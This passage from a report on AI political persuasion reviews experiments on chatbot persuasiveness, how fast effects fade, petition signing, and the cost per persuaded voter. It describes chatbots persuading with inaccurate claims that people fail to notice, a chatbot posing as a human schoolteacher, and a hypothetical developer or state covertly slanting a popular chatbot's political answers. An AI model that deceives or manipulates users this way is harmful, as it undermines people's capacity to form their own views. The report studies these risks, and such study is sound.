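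The comparison also put the humans at some disadvantage. They could not paste in text, as real propagandists routinely do, or type while the other person was writing. A human operator with a good stock of prepared arguments might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also changed the AI's speed and message length together, so we cannot tell which mattered more.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether the other person thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Easily produced claims therefore seem to persuade people whether or not anyone has checked them, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

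Another team also found that newer models are very persuasive, but its results make it less certain that the number of claims explains why. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans, in some cases with the same instruction to rely on information. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others.

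Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About 15% of the AI's effect remained. If 40% had survived each month, only 1% would have been left after five months, so opinion seems to slip back quickly at first and then more slowly. A chatbot campaign before an election would probably do best in the last few weeks, when human canvassers also work hardest.

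In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, over three times the 6.6 pence increase among those who talked to a canvasser. But the sums were small, participants had only just received the money, and the canvassers had to communicate by typing. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

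### From opinions to petitions

Most influence operations are eventually meant to get people to do something, such as vote, protest or stay at home. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

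The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others added 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did.

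That last result complicates the demand argument, which treats propaganda that reaches only sympathisers as mostly wasted. This is true when the aim is to convert opponents, but sympathisers are the right audience for a campaign meant to start a protest or raise turnout, and they are also the easiest to find and the most willing to talk. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries hardly any risk, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot could get people to protest as easily.

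### What it costs to persuade one voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a chatbot persuades a voter for $48 to $75 (the paper rounds the upper figure to $74), compared with $100 for traditional methods. Earlier in this report, that estimate suggested that chatbots were moderately cheaper, but it depends almost entirely on one pair of assumptions.

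The researchers first tested whether a chatbot could increase support for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some participants talked to the chatbot, and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, but the increase had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. In a second experiment on three issues, chatbots again did no better than videos, which this time were real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

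Cost then depends on three quantities:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact / (effect in the laboratory × share of that effect that survives outside it)

An advertisement on YouTube that viewers cannot skip costs about 5 cents per showing, according to political consultants who bought such advertising in 2024. For the share that survives, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well the video would work as a YouTube advertisement. Their median answer was that 14% of the laboratory effect would remain, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, so the cost was

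$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. That is $3.63 each for recruitment, plus about 5 cents for running the model, or $3.68 in total. They assumed that all of the laboratory effect would survive, so the cost was

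$3.68 / (0.05 × 1) = $74.

The other estimates used the same method. Paying people recruited through Meta a dollar to chat lowered the cost to $53, and using Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, lowered it to $48.

Chen and colleagues chose 1% because field experiments on campaign contact usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate how well messages work. They acknowledge that they may have overestimated the chatbot. Both choices make chatbots look better, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid understating a danger, but the comparison changes completely under other assumptions.

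| Share of the advertisement's laboratory effect that survives | Share of the chatbot's that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisement | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

If the experts' median applies to both, the chatbot costs about 48 to 74 times as much as the advertisement, because arranging a conversation costs between $2.39 and $3.68 and showing an advertisement costs 5 cents. To be worth buying, a conversation has to change proportionally more minds per contact than an advertisement does.

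The experts were judging advertisements, so 14% may be too low for chatbots. A person who types replies is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But even if the chatbot keeps its full effect, as in the second row, the advertisement is still about seven to ten times cheaper. The chatbot is cheaper only if advertising works about as badly as the most pessimistic expert expected.

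Better models narrow the cost gap between chatbots and advertisements but don't close it. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that four newer chatbots immediately raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If that 50% advantage lasted, the chatbot's cost in the third row would fall to about $230 to $350, still far more than the advertisement's $7.

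All these figures are rough for other reasons too. The five-point effect used for the advertisement came from a three-minute video, much longer than an ordinary advertisement. And a "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about a policy, not their vote. Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to move. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

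Running the model accounted for 5 cents of the $3.68 cost of a conversation, or 1.4%. By the budget formula, a campaign that got the model for free could hold only 1.4% more conversations with the same money. This result does not depend on the uncertain discounts.

Replacing a human with the model saves more, but the cost of recruitment limits that saving too. If a person took 14 minutes over each conversation at $5.47 an hour, the wage in the earlier example of a Russian operation, the labour would cost $1.28 and the whole conversation $4.91. Switching to AI would let the operator hold a third more conversations for the same money. If the AI replaced staff who earn $30 an hour, the operator could hold nearly three times as many. The saving is therefore larger for campaigns that would otherwise employ skilled people than for those that already use cheap labour.

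### Getting people to talk

The cost figures illustrate a more general argument. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin (2025) points out that a widely seen item often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than a typical one, while a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually changes more minds than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

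Chatbots make the trade-off between reach and effect per person unusually steep. The first Meta campaign reached 14,523 accounts, 650 people clicked, and 55 said something to the chatbot, or one for every 264 accounts. If the advertisement had carried the argument itself, as Doppelganger's cartoons did, it would have needed only 1/264 of a conversation's effect on each person to change as many minds.

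Offering money produced more conversations but did not make people much keener to talk. Chen and colleagues report that 59% of people in the paid campaign said nothing to the chatbot, and many of them presumably wanted only the dollar.

The ten million conversations imagined at the start of this section would require advertisements to reach 2.6 billion accounts at the unpaid campaign's response rate. Recruitment would cost about $36 million, compared with $500,000 for the model. The researchers advertised openly for a university, which may have made people more willing to respond. A campaign with a famous candidate or a more entertaining chatbot might do better, but the price of the AI would matter only if the campaign did enormously better.

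People may also dislike the idea of a campaign contacting them through a chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Some read that a human campaigner would contact them, and others that an AI chatbot would. In both countries, people who read about the chatbot found the contact less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They were also keener to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organisation behind it.

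However, they were just as willing to take part when the campaigner was a machine as when it was a human. Average interest was slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale in both cases. That is much higher than the Meta campaign's results would suggest, but expressing mild interest in a survey is easier than starting a conversation.

The dislike matters most to organisations that want people to trust them, such as parties and charities. A covert operator has no reputation to protect and can pretend that the chatbot is a person. That pretence may not make the chatbot much more persuasive once the conversation has started. In the 2025 experiment on immigration, a chatbot that claimed to be a schoolteacher called Nicole was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI.

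Hackenburg and colleagues, in the study with the debaters, cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. One of their sources is a case study by the company Convos on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A company's account of its own work can show that such outreach happens, but a randomised trial would be much better evidence of how well it works.

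Such a trial would need a very large sample if few people reply. Suppose a campaign texts voters, 1% of them have a real conversation with its chatbot, and the chatbot changes the minds of 10% of those. The average effect on everyone texted is 0.1 percentage points, and by a standard rule of thumb, researchers would need about four million people in each group to detect it. If they instead waited until people replied, and then randomly gave them either the political conversation or an unrelated one, about 400 people in each group would be enough. This would measure the effect on people who choose to talk, and the reply rate would show how rare they are.

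The Meta campaigns provide field evidence only on the reply rate. Nobody measured whether those 55 people changed their minds, and the researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through Prolific.

Operators might also use fake accounts to join conversations already under way, such as in a Facebook group, instead of recruiting people to visit a chatbot. This is part of the idea behind AI swarms. But few people in a group discussion will spend 14 minutes answering one stranger, so the large effects from the experiments may not carry over to these groups.

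### Chatbots that people already use

A company whose chatbot people already consult does not need to recruit them into a conversation. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. They start the conversation themselves, often to get information, and may trust the answer more than they would trust a campaign.

Without recruitment, a conversation in the 2025 study would have cost only the 5 cents for running the model, the same as showing the YouTube advertisement. If both retained 14% of their laboratory effect, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with either method. The company's extra cost would be even lower, because it would have answered the question anyway and slanting the answer adds almost nothing.

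An outside operator cannot easily use a chatbot's conversations to persuade people. A Russian contractor with a ChatGPT account can use it to write articles, but the account gives it no control over what ChatGPT tells other users. The contractor can publish pages and hope that the chatbot finds them, as the Pravda network may be doing, or it can build its own chatbot and have to recruit users again.

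Persuasive models are easy to obtain. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small version of Llama that anyone can download and used a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator can therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission, but it lacks that company's users.

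The company that trains a popular chatbot may control what it says, as may a business that builds a product on the model and writes its instructions, or a government with power over either of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the same model, its developer could still decide which positions it would argue for and which it would refuse. Chen and colleagues (2026) also worry about outsiders gaining control of AI systems that people rely on for political advice.

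*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* warns about states controlling chatbots. A state that controlled a popular one would have an audience from the first day, as the Nazis did when they took over German radio.

A small slant could matter at that scale. If 100 million people use a chatbot, 5% of them ask it about a disputed policy, and slanted answers change the minds of 1% of those who ask, 50,000 people would change their minds. That effect per person is far smaller than in any of the experiments, and the total is large mainly because so many people use the chatbot.

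But the effect could be even smaller in everyday use. In the experiments, researchers chose the subject and told the model to argue, whereas ordinary users choose the subject themselves and can leave when the chatbot starts to lecture them. They can also ask a rival chatbot. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers would be taking a commercial risk, because journalists and researchers can put the same question to it thousands of times and publish the results. A slant that appeared only for certain users or in certain countries would be harder to catch. Ordinary users might not notice it at all, given how badly participants in the experiments judged the accuracy of what they read.

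Daily use also allows for repetition, which none of these follow-ups tested. An effect that falls from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months is a weak basis for lasting influence if people have only one conversation. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day could encounter the same slant hundreds of times over that period. The effects might add up or level off after the first few conversations, or the repetition might make the user suspicious.
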